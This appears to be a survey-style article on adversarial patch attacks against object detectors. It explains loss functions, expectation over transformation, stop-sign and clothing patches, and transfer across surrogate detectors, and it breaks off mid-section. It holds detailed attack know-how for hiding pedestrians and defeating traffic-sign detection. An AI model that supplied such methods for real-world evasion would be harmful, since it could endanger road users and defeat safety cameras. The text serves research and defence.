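# Adversarial patch attacks on object detectors: construction, success rate by patch size, and the safety claims they test

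## What is an adversarial patch, and what does it attack?

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, printed on paper or shown on a screen, that an attacker computes to make an image-recognition model err whenever the pattern is in the camera's view. Much of the safety research concerns patches against object detectors, which take an image and return boxes around the things in it, each with a class label such as "person" or "stop sign" and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and robots use detectors to find people, vehicles and signs. A patch may cause a detector to miss a pedestrian, label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, or report a car on an empty road. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea for classifiers, which give a whole image a single label, and *DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) extended it to detectors.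 A patch's effect depends on its size, what the attacker knows about the detector, and whether it is tested on edited image files or in front of a real camera.

### What a detector outputs

A detector's raw output is a long list of candidate boxes, most of them useless. According to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), each candidate usually has four numbers for the box's position and size, a score for each class, and in many models an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object.

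The original detector in the YOLO family, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), divides an image into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell proposes two boxes, giving 98 candidates per image. Each box has a confidence score, and each cell has a probability for every class, assuming the cell contains an object. The detector multiplies the box's confidence by the cell's class probability to get the box's final score for that class. For example, a box with confidence 0.8, in a cell where "person" has probability 0.9, scores 0.72 for "person".

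Software then drops every box that scores below a confidence threshold. One object often produces several overlapping boxes, so a further step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others of the same class that overlap it too much. In *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020), which describes an attack on the later model YOLOv3, a person counted as missed once the confidence fell below 0.3. To hide a person from the detector, a patch can therefore lower a score from just 0.35 to 0.29, provided that it also leaves every other candidate box around that person below 0.3.

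YOLO is a one-stage detector, which predicts boxes and classes together in a single pass through the network. In Faster R-CNN, the standard two-stage detector, the first stage is a region proposal network. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) explains that this network places template boxes of different sizes and shapes, called anchors, across the image's features (the grid of numbers that earlier layers compute from the pixels). It gives each anchor an objectness score and adjusts its coordinates. The second stage classifies the remaining proposals and refines their boxes.

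*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) proposed DETR, a transformer detector that uses an attention mechanism to relate every part of the image to every other part. A fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, then produces one prediction per vector, either a box with a class or "no object". Training matches predictions to real objects one to one, so the model learns not to produce duplicates and needs no non-maximum suppression. *YOLO26* (2026) lists two recent one-stage models, YOLOv10 and YOLO26, as also free of that step.

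Researchers have not settled which detector family is easiest to fool. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that found two-stage detectors harder to attack than one-stage ones. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports the reverse for an attack that uses only the detector's output scores. The attack suppressed the target in 89.7% of cases on the two-stage Faster R-CNN, 77.5% on the one-stage YOLOv5 and 59.1% on YOLOS, a transformer. Most of the older evidence comes from one-stage and two-stage detectors, which rely on convolutional networks, and *Corrupting Attention* (2026) says that attacks designed for these detectors transfer poorly to transformers.

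### IoU, precision, recall and average precision

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by people. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are aligned except that one is shifted 20 pixels to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A shift of 50 pixels lowers it to 0.33. *VATLD* (2020), a paper on assessing traffic-light detectors, gives the usual convention. A detection with an IoU of at least 0.5 is a true positive (TP), one below that is a false positive (FP), and a real object with no detection is a false negative (FN).

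Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, TP/(TP + FN). Both change with the confidence threshold. Suppose that the test images contain four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes, here in order of confidence:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
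| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and the detector misses the fourth pedestrian. AP is therefore 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. At each level of recall, the calculation uses the highest precision at that level or beyond, so it ignores the dip at the third box. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes.

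A patch can lower AP by hiding people or by adding false detections. If a patch hides the pedestrian whom the detector found with confidence 0.95, AP drops to 0.42. If it hides nobody but adds two false "pedestrian" boxes with confidence 0.99, AP drops to 0.38, even though the detector still finds the same three people. To avoid counting false detections at the patch, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, removed them before calculating their scores. AP also depends on the confidence threshold. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, measured an mAP of 55.4% for YOLOv3 without a patch when they kept every box above 0.001, and 40.9% when they kept only boxes above 0.5.

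### A small region, changed without limit

Most earlier work on fooling image models changed every pixel slightly. The attacker searches for an altered image x′ that maximises the model's probability for a wrong label, while keeping each pixel within a small amount ε of its value in the original image x. People usually do not notice the change. This method is much better suited to an attacker who can edit the image file than to one on the street, who cannot control every pixel that a passing camera records.

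A patch trades one limit for another. Saha and colleagues write the patched image as

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + z ⊙ m

where z is the pattern, m is a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the image stays as it was. Inside it, z can take any value that a pixel can have. What restrains the attacker is the area of the mask, so the size of a patch plays the part that ε plays for faint perturbations. Defences that assume the altered image lies close to the original do not carry over, because a patch can be as garish as the attacker likes. Brown and colleagues added that many systems run with no person checking each input, so an attacker may not care whether the pattern is conspicuous.

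### Why a patch can affect objects elsewhere in the image

A poster at the edge of a scene can make a detector miss a pedestrian elsewhere in it, because the detector's output for one place depends on pixels from far away. Each layer of the network combines neighbouring values from the layer below, so the region of the image that influences a given value, called its receptive field, widens with depth. Saha and colleagues explain that in YOLO and similar detectors, the receptive fields of the final outputs span the whole image. Redmon and colleagues had presented this as a strength, crediting whole-image context with cutting YOLO's background errors to less than half those of Fast R-CNN, an earlier two-stage detector. The attention layers in DETR connect distant parts of the image even more directly.

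Saha and colleagues tested how far an attacker could exploit a detector's reliance on context. They put a 100 by 100 pixel patch in the top-left corner of 416 by 416 pixel images, covering just under 6% of the area, and used only images in which the patch overlapped no object of the class under attack. For each image, they tuned a pattern to stop YOLOv2 from detecting that class. Mean AP fell from 76.0% to 55.4%, so the detector kept nearly three quarters of its original score even though the attack was fitted to each image separately. A white square or a square of random noise in the same corner did not reduce accuracy, so the drop came from the pattern, not from covering the corner. Training the detector to rely less on pixels outside an object's own box made it more robust, which supports the explanation by context.

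### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object by pushing the scores of its boxes below the threshold. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that isn't there by raising the scores of empty boxes. A mislabelling attack leaves the object detected but changes its class, as when a sticker makes the detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Nguyen and colleagues call these object vanishing, object fabrication and miscategorisation. They also describe attacks on speed, which create so many false boxes that non-maximum suppression slows and the detector can no longer keep up with live video.

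The position of the patch affects what a result proves. A patch on the object, such as on the face of a sign or a person's chest, hides part of it, and a detector may well miss a partly covered object whatever the pattern. To separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the object, researchers need a control patch of the same size in the same place, with a plain or random pattern. A patch beside the object covers none of it, so it has to work through context or by attracting the detector's candidate boxes. This is harder, but the attacker doesn't have to touch the object.

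In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, which show how the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. A black-box attacker has none of these. They can either send images to the target and record the boxes and scores it returns, or build the patch on a model they do have, called a surrogate, and rely on transfer, meaning that the patch also works on the target. Nguyen and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial knowledge, such as a familiar architecture with unknown weights. These terms are sometimes used loosely. For example, Liu and colleagues call DPatch a black-box attack, although they used one detector's gradients to compute each patch and then tried it on another detector.

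### From classifiers to detectors

*PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, credits Brown and colleagues with the first patch attack and mentions a concurrent one, LaVAN, that was limited to digital images. Brown and colleagues optimised a single pattern over many photographs, placing it at a random position, size and angle in each, so that it would work in scenes outside the training set. VGG16, a standard classifier, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed copy of the patch on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, was much less effective than the computed patches. In a black-box test, they built the patch on four classifiers and tried it on a fifth.

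A classifier gives an image one label, so a patch can determine that label by being more salient than anything else in view. A detector labels each object separately, so Brown and colleagues expected it to label their patch a toaster without changing its labels for the other objects. Liu and colleagues pasted the toaster patch into a scene and found that Faster R-CNN still recognised all the objects. They attributed this to the number of targets, since by their count Faster R-CNN generates about 20,000 regions for classification, while a classifier makes a single decision.

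DPatch therefore attacks the bounding boxes and class labels together. By default, the patch is a 40-by-40-pixel square in the top-left corner of the image, away from the objects under attack. During training, Liu and colleagues used a false annotation that listed the patch as the only object in the image, with its true coordinates and a label of their choice (or the label 0, in the untargeted version). They adjusted the patch's pixels to reduce the difference between the detector's output and this annotation, leaving the detector unchanged.

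On Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of photographs with 20 object classes, the untargeted patch cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1% to 2.9%. For YOLO, which started at 65.7%, the paper reports 0, but its figures for the 20 classes average about 3.4%. The choice of label made a large difference: a 20-by-20-pixel patch with the label "tv" cut Faster R-CNN to 1.0%, while the label "boat" left it at 33.5%. A patch built on YOLO also worked on Faster R-CNN, reducing it to 1.7%, but an untargeted patch built on images from another dataset, COCO, left it at 28.0%. Liu and colleagues counted where the detectors' candidate regions fell and found that they clustered at the patch, but spread over the whole image without it.

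These tests all used digital images, and Lee and Kolter found that Liu and colleagues had never clipped the patch's pixel values to the valid range, so the pattern could contain colours that no image file, screen or printer can represent. In Lee and Kolter's own runs on YOLOv3, an unclipped DPatch cut mAP from 55.4% to 9.2%. A clipped one cut it only to 39.6%, which made it only slightly more effective than a random image would have been. The clipped test also moved, rotated and resized the patch and varied its brightness, so clipping does not explain the whole difference. Under the same conditions, Lee and Kolter's own patch cut mAP to 13.8%. They used a simpler objective, which was to increase the detector's error on the real objects, with no reward for detecting the patch. They noticed that detectors often reported DPatch with high confidence and still found everything else, much as Brown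 and colleagues had predicted. Lee and Kolter also printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam, where it suppressed detections of objects it did not touch, though less reliably for those further away.

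## How is a patch built when the attacker has the model?

An attacker who has the detector's weights can compute a patch by gradient descent, the same method used to train the detector. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the detector's errors on a set of images. To build a patch, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the patch's pixels until the detector's scores move in the desired direction. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) used this procedure to hide people from a detector, and later attacks on person detectors reuse most of its parts.

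### The optimisation loop

Thys and colleagues wanted a piece of cardboard, about 40 cm square, that would hide whoever held it from the detector YOLOv2. They took photographs of pedestrians from a dataset called INRIA and ran the detector on them to get a box around each person. They then filled a square patch with random pixel values and repeated four steps:

1. Distort the patch at random, for example by rotating it, and paste it onto every person in a batch of photographs, at a fixed position relative to the person's box.
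2. Run the detector on these photographs and compute a loss, a single number that is high while the detector still finds the people.
3. Work backwards through the detector and the pasting step to get the gradient of the loss for each pixel of the patch.
4. Change the patch's pixels a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

For a photograph x, a patch P and a random distortion t, the pasted image is

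x′ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + t(P) ⊙ m

This is Saha and colleagues' formula, except that the same distortion now applies to both the patch and its mask m. The photograph x is fixed, so the gradient updates change only P. Every operation between the patch and the loss, including the rotation and resizing, must have a gradient.

The attacker needs no hand-labelled images because the detector supplies the boxes. Thys and colleagues suggested that footage from the site under attack would give a stronger patch for that site, but they did not test this.

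### Averaging over viewing conditions

A printed patch never reaches the camera exactly as its designer drew it. Expectation over transformation (EoT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced for attacks on classifiers, therefore looks for the patch that works best on average:

minimise over P: E[ L(f(x′)) ], with x drawn from X and t from T

Here f is the detector, L is the loss, X is the set of photographs, T is the range of distortions and E is the average over both. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so each round of the loop estimates it from a random sample. Thys and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, varied its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise.

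A patch may fail under conditions that its designer did not simulate. In *ShapeShifter* (2018), Chen, Cornelius and colleagues printed altered stop signs to fool Faster R-CNN, but left steep viewing angles out of the optimisation. At 60 degrees, the detector recognised all three of their strongest designs as stop signs. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues found that their first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so they added random positions and rotations to the optimisation.

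### The three parts of the loss

Thys and colleagues minimised a weighted sum:

L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. At each step the gradient acts on the box with that score, and once the score has dropped, another box may have the highest score. The other two terms make the patch easier to print and film. They come from earlier work on printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition.

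The smoothness term, L_tv or total variation, compares each pixel with its neighbours below and to the right:

L_tv = Σ √((p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²)

Suppose a grey patch of 2 by 2 pixels has brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.9 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.6 and 0.1 in the bottom row. The top-left pixel differs by 0.3 from the one below and by 0.4 from the one to its right, so it contributes √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The top-right pixel has only a neighbour below and contributes 0.4. The bottom-left pixel has only a neighbour to the right and contributes 0.5. The bottom-right pixel contributes nothing, so the total is 1.4.

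The printability term, L_nps or non-printability score, adds up each pixel's distance from the nearest colour that the printer can produce:

L_nps = Σ min |p − c|, over the printable colours c

Suppose the printer can produce greys of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The pixels at 0.9 and 0.6 are each 0.1 away from the nearest printable grey, and the other two match printable greys exactly, so the score is 0.2.

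A flatter patch, with 0.6 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.5 and 0.4 in the bottom row, has the same printability score of 0.2, but its total variation is only about 0.34. The optimiser will therefore favour the more contrasting patch only if it lowers objectness enough to offset its higher total variation. The weights α and β set this trade-off, and Thys and colleagues chose them by experiment.

### Objectness or class score

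Thys and colleagues built one patch to lower YOLOv2's objectness scores, one to lower the probability of "person", and one to lower the product of the two. They pasted each patch onto people in the INRIA test photographs, with the same random distortions as in training, and counted how many people the detector still found at a threshold of 0.4.

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise (control) | 87.1% |
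| Built to lower class score only | 77.6% |
| Built to lower objectness × class score | 39.3% |
| Built to lower objectness only | 26.5% |

Recall without a patch is 100% because the researchers used the detector's own boxes on the clean photographs as the correct answers. A patch of random noise hid about 13% of the people from the detector, so covering part of the body explains only a small share of the objectness patch's effect. The class-score patch did little better than the noise patch.

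The likely reason is that a patch can lower a box's "person" probability only by raising that of another class, while most of a real person is still visible around the patch. Thys and colleagues saw this when they minimised the product of the two scores. One patch began to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. They pointed out that such a patch transfers less well to detectors whose training data has no teddy bears. Lowering objectness suppresses the box whatever its class, so the patch doesn't have to resemble any other object.

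This advantage depends on the detector. Nguyen and colleagues note that some detectors have no separate objectness score, so the attacker lowers class confidence instead. Most of the attacks in their survey target class confidence.

Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch. They wrote that it seemed to work quite well if held in the right position, but they gave no success rate.

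### Methods for stop signs

Researchers attacked detectors with altered stop signs before Thys and colleagues tried to hide people from them. A stop sign is flat and always has the same shape and colours, so an attacker can start from one picture of it and simulate other views. But the attacker usually wants people to still see a stop sign, and the pattern has to work from a distance.

ShapeShifter was built for Faster R-CNN, which may cover one sign with many region proposals and classify each of them separately. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged the classification loss over all the proposals, and added a penalty for departing from the look of a real sign:

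E[ (1/m) Σ L(proposal i, y′) ] + c·‖altered sign − real sign‖²

Here m is the number of proposals, y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and c sets how closely the result must resemble a real sign. Non-maximum suppression, which thins out the proposals, has no gradient, so in each round Chen and colleagues let the detector choose its proposals, held them fixed, and computed gradients through the classification stage only. They wrote each pixel as the hyperbolic tangent of an unrestricted number, which keeps it within the valid range and avoids the impossible colours that Lee and Kolter found in DPatch. They changed only the red part of the sign, so the white lettering stayed legible.

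Chen and colleagues photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Faster R-CNN labelled one sign "person" in 87% of the photographs, and in 93% its top detection was something other than a stop sign or it detected nothing. In a video from a car approaching that sign at 5 to 15 miles per hour, the detector recognised it as a stop sign in one of 405 frames. The detector recognised an ordinary stop sign beside the altered one in every frame, which rules out distance and lighting as the cause. Chen and colleagues did not film a sign with a random pattern over the red area, so the test cannot show whether the computed pattern caused the failures or whether repainting most of the sign would have been enough.

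Eykholt and colleagues adapted RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), their earlier attack on classifiers, to YOLOv2. That detector proposes 1,805 boxes per image, five for each cell of a 19 by 19 grid. The adapted attack minimised the highest stop-sign probability among those boxes. A mask confined the pattern to either a poster covering the whole face of the sign or two rectangular stickers. The classifier version had limited the overall size of the change, but on detectors this gave pixelated patterns that worked poorly from further away. Penalising total variation instead increased the range.

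They filmed each sign from 30 feet away until it left the camera's view. YOLOv2 missed the poster in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. With stickers, it missed the sign in 85.0% and 63.5%. The stickers did especially badly when part of the sign was out of view, probably because part of the pattern was too.

Eykholt and colleagues also tried an appearing attack. The optimiser first raised the detector's confidence that a box contained some object. Once that confidence passed 0.2, the optimiser raised the probability of "stop sign". With several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLOv2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers called these results preliminary.

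Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended the range to 25 metres and 60 degrees. For hiding attacks, they made two additions:

- **Hidden layers.** They ran the detector on two copies of an image, one with a clean sign and one with the altered sign, and compared the values that its inner layers computed for the region of the sign. The loss rewarded a large difference, so the pattern disturbed the sign's features before they reached the output.
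- **Realistic backgrounds.** They noticed that detectors recognise a stop sign more readily outdoors and on a pole. They collected street scenes with a search engine and pasted the altered sign where a real one would stand, so that the optimiser had to overcome this help from context.

In videos taken facing the sign, from 5 to 25 metres, realistic backgrounds raised the success rate against YOLOv3 from 31% to 53%, and the hidden-layer term raised it to 60%. Against Faster R-CNN, the backgrounds raised the rate from 43% to 67%. The success rate of "up to 92.4%" in Zhao and colleagues' abstract comes from indoor video of YOLOv3, and the corresponding outdoor rate was 53%.

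Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack used a poster with one pattern nested inside another. YOLOv3 looks for objects at three scales, and they considered the small-object scale the easiest to fool because it relies on the fewest pixels. The whole poster is small enough to act on that scale from far away, but only its centre is small enough close up, so they optimised the whole poster for distant views and the centre alone for near ones. On a cloudy day, the attack succeeded in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, at every angle tested. They also capped the colour saturation of their patterns because they had found that printers reproduce dull colours more faithfully.

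All three projects attacked detectors trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday objects whose 80 classes include only one traffic sign, the stop sign. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) points out this limitation of the early attacks. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, instead trained YOLOv5 on 50 kinds of traffic sign and attacked the 40 km/h speed limit sign, because the production car they also tested recognised only speed limits.

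Jia and colleagues added blur to the simulated distortions to imitate camera shake, and lowered the resolution to imitate distance. YOLOv5 outputs 25,200 boxes for a 640 by 640 pixel image, most of them irrelevant to the sign. For a hiding attack, they kept only boxes that overlapped the sign with an IoU above 0.5, then took the ten with the highest objectness P. The loss averaged 1/(1 − P) over these boxes. A box with P = 0.9 contributes 10 and one with P = 0.5 contributes 2, so the optimisation focuses on the boxes with the highest objectness.

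Jia and colleagues used a separate loss for each of four goals, then filmed the printed signs from a car at 20 to 30 km/h, starting 30 metres away on a sunny day. They reported success in 96.5% of frames for hiding the sign, 90.5% for causing any wrong label, 92.9% for turning "40" into "60", and 60.5% for getting a meaningless pattern detected as a sign. These rates do not show that their method works better than the older ones, because the detectors, signs, distances and confidence thresholds all differed.

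### From cardboard to clothing

A flat square of cardboard works only while it faces the camera. Thys and colleagues proposed printing the pattern on a T-shirt, and others soon did. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) describes one such attempt. Clothing is harder to design for than a sign because the body bends and moves, fabric printing loses fine detail, and several cameras may see the wearer from different angles (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, 2023). One early response was to warp the patch during optimisation as if it were on wrinkled cloth.

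Attackers can also cover the whole garment. Hu and colleagues' AdvTexture (2022) is a pattern that repeats without seams, so any piece cut from it should still work. In *DePatch* (2024), Cheng, Zhang and colleagues filmed three people wearing AdvTexture, first as a poster on the chest and then as full garments. With the full garments, the success rate against YOLOv2 rose from 56% to 78% at 1.5 metres, from 81% to 100% at 3 metres, and from 17% to 33% at 4.5 metres. These figures count a badly placed box as a success, even though the detector has still detected a person.

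Cheng and colleagues also found that older patches work less well when partly covered. In digital tests on INRIA, the patch from Thys and colleagues cut YOLOv2's average precision for people to 32.9%, but covering a random 30% of the patch raised it back to 74.7%. A noise patch left it at about 96% in both cases. To make their own patch work when partly covered, Cheng and colleagues divided it into blocks and made a random 20% to 50% of them transparent in each round of optimisation, so that no part's effect would depend on the others. This patch cut average precision to 20.1% when whole and 45.9% when 30% covered.

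The newest methods optimise clothes on a simulated person. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) dressed a walking figure in a shirt, trousers and a hat, and simulated how the cloth moved. Earlier methods treated each frame separately, which can leave moments when the detector finds the wearer. Zhou and colleagues gave more weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident. With their settings, if two frames have confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets 83% of the weight. They also replaced the printability penalty with a hard limit of six base colours per garment, plus mixtures of those colours. The software first converts the six to printing inks and back so that all of them are printable.

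*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds clothing camouflage from small tiles. The optimiser adjusts the shapes within each tile and chooses which tile goes in each square of a grid. Choosing one tile from a set has no gradient, so the software uses a single tile per square when it draws the clothes, but treats the choice as a weighted mixture of all the tiles when it computes gradients. It then renders the dressed figure from many angles and pastes it into street scenes using the same mask formula as before, applied to the whole person instead of a patch. In digital tests, the clothes had an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors.

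Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, reported that real garments had a 96.1% success rate against an undefended Faster R-CNN in the physical world. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) extended the approach to detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. Five volunteers wearing the clothes evaded several such detectors, in tests that used ordinary clothes and random patterns as controls.

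### Natural-looking patches and what they cost

A patch optimised freely tends to look like a garish blur, which a guard or passer-by may notice. To make it look more natural, an attacker can set P = G(z), where G is an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic picture. The loop stays the same, except that the gradients pass through the frozen generator and change z instead of changing the pixels directly. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) includes two such attacks among its test patches. One searches the inputs of a generative adversarial network for a picture of a dog that also hides people from the detector. The other adjusts the internal representation of a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step, and produces a picture of a Pomeranian. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes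 several more diffusion attacks on detectors, including one that uses EoT so that the patch still works after printing.

Restricting the patch to images the generator can produce should weaken it somewhat. An attacker who adjusts pixels freely can also produce any of those images, so the best natural patch can at most equal the best unrestricted patch of the same size. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* describes the same trade-off for wearable attacks, where the strongest patterns often have high contrast.

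In the stop-sign experiments, less conspicuous attacks succeeded much less often. Chen and colleagues made a second version of their "person" sign, doubling the penalty c so that it looked more like a real stop sign. The share of photographs that Faster R-CNN labelled "person" dropped from 87% to 13%, though part of the gap may be due to the two versions being printed on different printers. Zhao and colleagues tried red stickers that blended into the sign. Outdoors, these succeeded in about 30% of frames, while every other style reached at least 53% against YOLOv3 and 78% against Faster R-CNN.

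Full outfits can make up for this loss by covering more of the body. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, the 2019 patch from Thys and colleagues succeeded 12.6% of the time, far less often than the camouflage Wang and colleagues designed. But the patch covers a small part of the body and was designed to be seen from the front, whereas the camouflage covers a shirt and trousers and was optimised for many viewpoints. The comparison therefore shows that fairly natural-looking clothing can work, but not how much stronger it would be if its designers ignored appearance.

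## How is a patch built without access to the model?

An attacker who lacks the detector's weights cannot compute its gradients, so must either rely on transfer from surrogate models or query the target. Transfer requires no contact with the target beforehand, but the attacker has to assume that a pattern that fools the surrogates will also fool the target. An attacker who queries the target can do without surrogates, but needs it to process thousands of images and, for most methods, report its confidence scores.

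### Transfer from one detector to another

For a transfer attack, most researchers download a public detector, build the patch against it, and test how well the patch works on the target. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, objected that a transfer attacker must know the target's architecture and training data and must train a surrogate at great expense, but that would apply to an attacker who wanted a close copy of the target.

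A patch built on one detector sometimes works very well on another. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* reports average precision for people when a patch covers part of each person. A patch built on YOLOv2 cut a Faster R-CNN from 82.2% to 21.5%. A plain grey patch cut it to 50.0%, so the pattern accounts for nearly half of the drop and covering the body for the rest. Patches also worked on detectors with the same architecture retrained from scratch. But transfer was uneven, as YOLOv3 scored 18.1% against the YOLOv2 patch and 40.2% against a patch built on the Faster R-CNN.

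Transformers show a similar imbalance. Lapid and colleagues found that patches built on a DETR model cut four convolutional detectors to between 44% and 56%, while patches built on those four left DETR at 77% to 80%. This may be partly because DETR was harder to fool in general, since even the patch built for it left it at 57%.

### Why several surrogates help

A patch optimised on one detector may exploit a quirk of that detector. If the attacker optimises over several detectors at once, a quirk of one of them does little to lower the total loss, so the optimiser favours patterns that work on all of them. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* uses this loss:

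L = E[ Σ max(S_ij + 1, 0)² ], summed over boxes i and detectors j

S_ij is the score that detector j gives to candidate box i, and a positive score means the detector reports a person there. Once a score is below −1, lowering it further does not improve the objective.

Suppose there are two detectors, each with one relevant box. Patch A produces a score of −3 on the first detector and +2 on the second, while patch B produces −0.5 on both. On the first detector alone, A has a loss of 0 and B a loss of 0.25, so the optimiser selects A. Over both detectors, A has a total loss of 9 and B a total loss of 0.5, so the optimiser selects B, which hides the person from both. B is also more likely to work against a third detector that the attacker has never seen.

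*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) supports this intuition with a theorem about adversarial attacks in general. The theorem splits an attack's shortfall on unseen models into a part that shrinks when the attack is strong against the surrogates and a part that shrinks when the surrogates are diverse. These two aims conflict because a diverse set of models is harder to fool thoroughly.

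*Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022), a study of patterned clothes that hide people from thermal cameras, compared patterns built on one surrogate model with patterns built on four. In digital tests, a pattern built on YOLOv3 alone lowered the average precision of three unseen detectors, Deformable DETR, RetinaNet and Libra R-CNN, by 13.7%, 25.3% and 32.7%. A pattern built on YOLOv2, YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN lowered it by 24.7%, 58.2% and 66.9%. Adding surrogates helped least against Deformable DETR, the only transformer among the targets and the one least like the surrogates.

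Building a patch on more surrogate models does not always help. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, YOLOv3 kept 39.0% against a patch built on both YOLOv2 and a Faster R-CNN, compared with 18.1% against one built on YOLOv2 alone. A patch built on the Faster R-CNN alone gave almost the same result as the combined patch, so the Faster R-CNN may have dominated the optimisation.

### AdvAD and results on unseen detectors

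Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tried to prevent one surrogate from dominating. Their method, AdvAD, gives each surrogate m a weight α_m and changes the weights during optimisation. The total loss is a weighted sum, so its derivative with respect to α_m is that surrogate's own loss L_m, and the update is

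α_m ← α_m − η·L_m

where η is a small step size. The software then rescales the weights. For example, suppose that two surrogates start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 2 and 1. With η = 0.1, the weights become 0.3 and 0.4, or 0.43 and 0.57 once rescaled to add up to 1. The rule therefore moves weight away from the detector with the larger loss. It made little difference in practice: without it, mAP was only 0.1 to 0.4 points higher.

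Zhu and colleagues built their main patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, using the INRIA photographs, and pasted it onto the centre of each object in COCO images. SSD, an older one-stage detector, was the only model in this test that they had not used to build the patch. They also tried other pairs of surrogates, which gives three results on an unseen detector:

| Patch built on | Unseen detector | mAP with the patch | mAP with a white patch (control) |
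|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | SSD | 32.1% | 52.1% |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | Faster R-CNN | 33.9% | 45.6% |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | YOLOv5 | 28.2% | 53.8% |

The pattern lowered the unseen detector's score by 12 to 26 points more than a white patch did. It is less clear how much of this comes from using two surrogates. AdvPatch, an older attack that Zhu and colleagues ran on YOLOv5 alone, left SSD with a score of 37.5%, about five points higher than AdvAD's main patch did. But it left Faster R-CNN with 33.6%, slightly lower than the patch built on YOLOv5 and SSD did.

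In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) used one surrogate per patch and changed the loss instead of adding surrogates. Their method, TriPatch, lowers the confidence of "person" boxes, reduces their overlap with the real person, and tries to disrupt non-maximum suppression by penalising overlap among the most confident boxes. They built a patch on each of eight detectors (seven YOLO models, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9, and Faster R-CNN) and tested each patch on all eight. They counted each detector's own output on clean images as correct, so every detector scored 100% without a patch.

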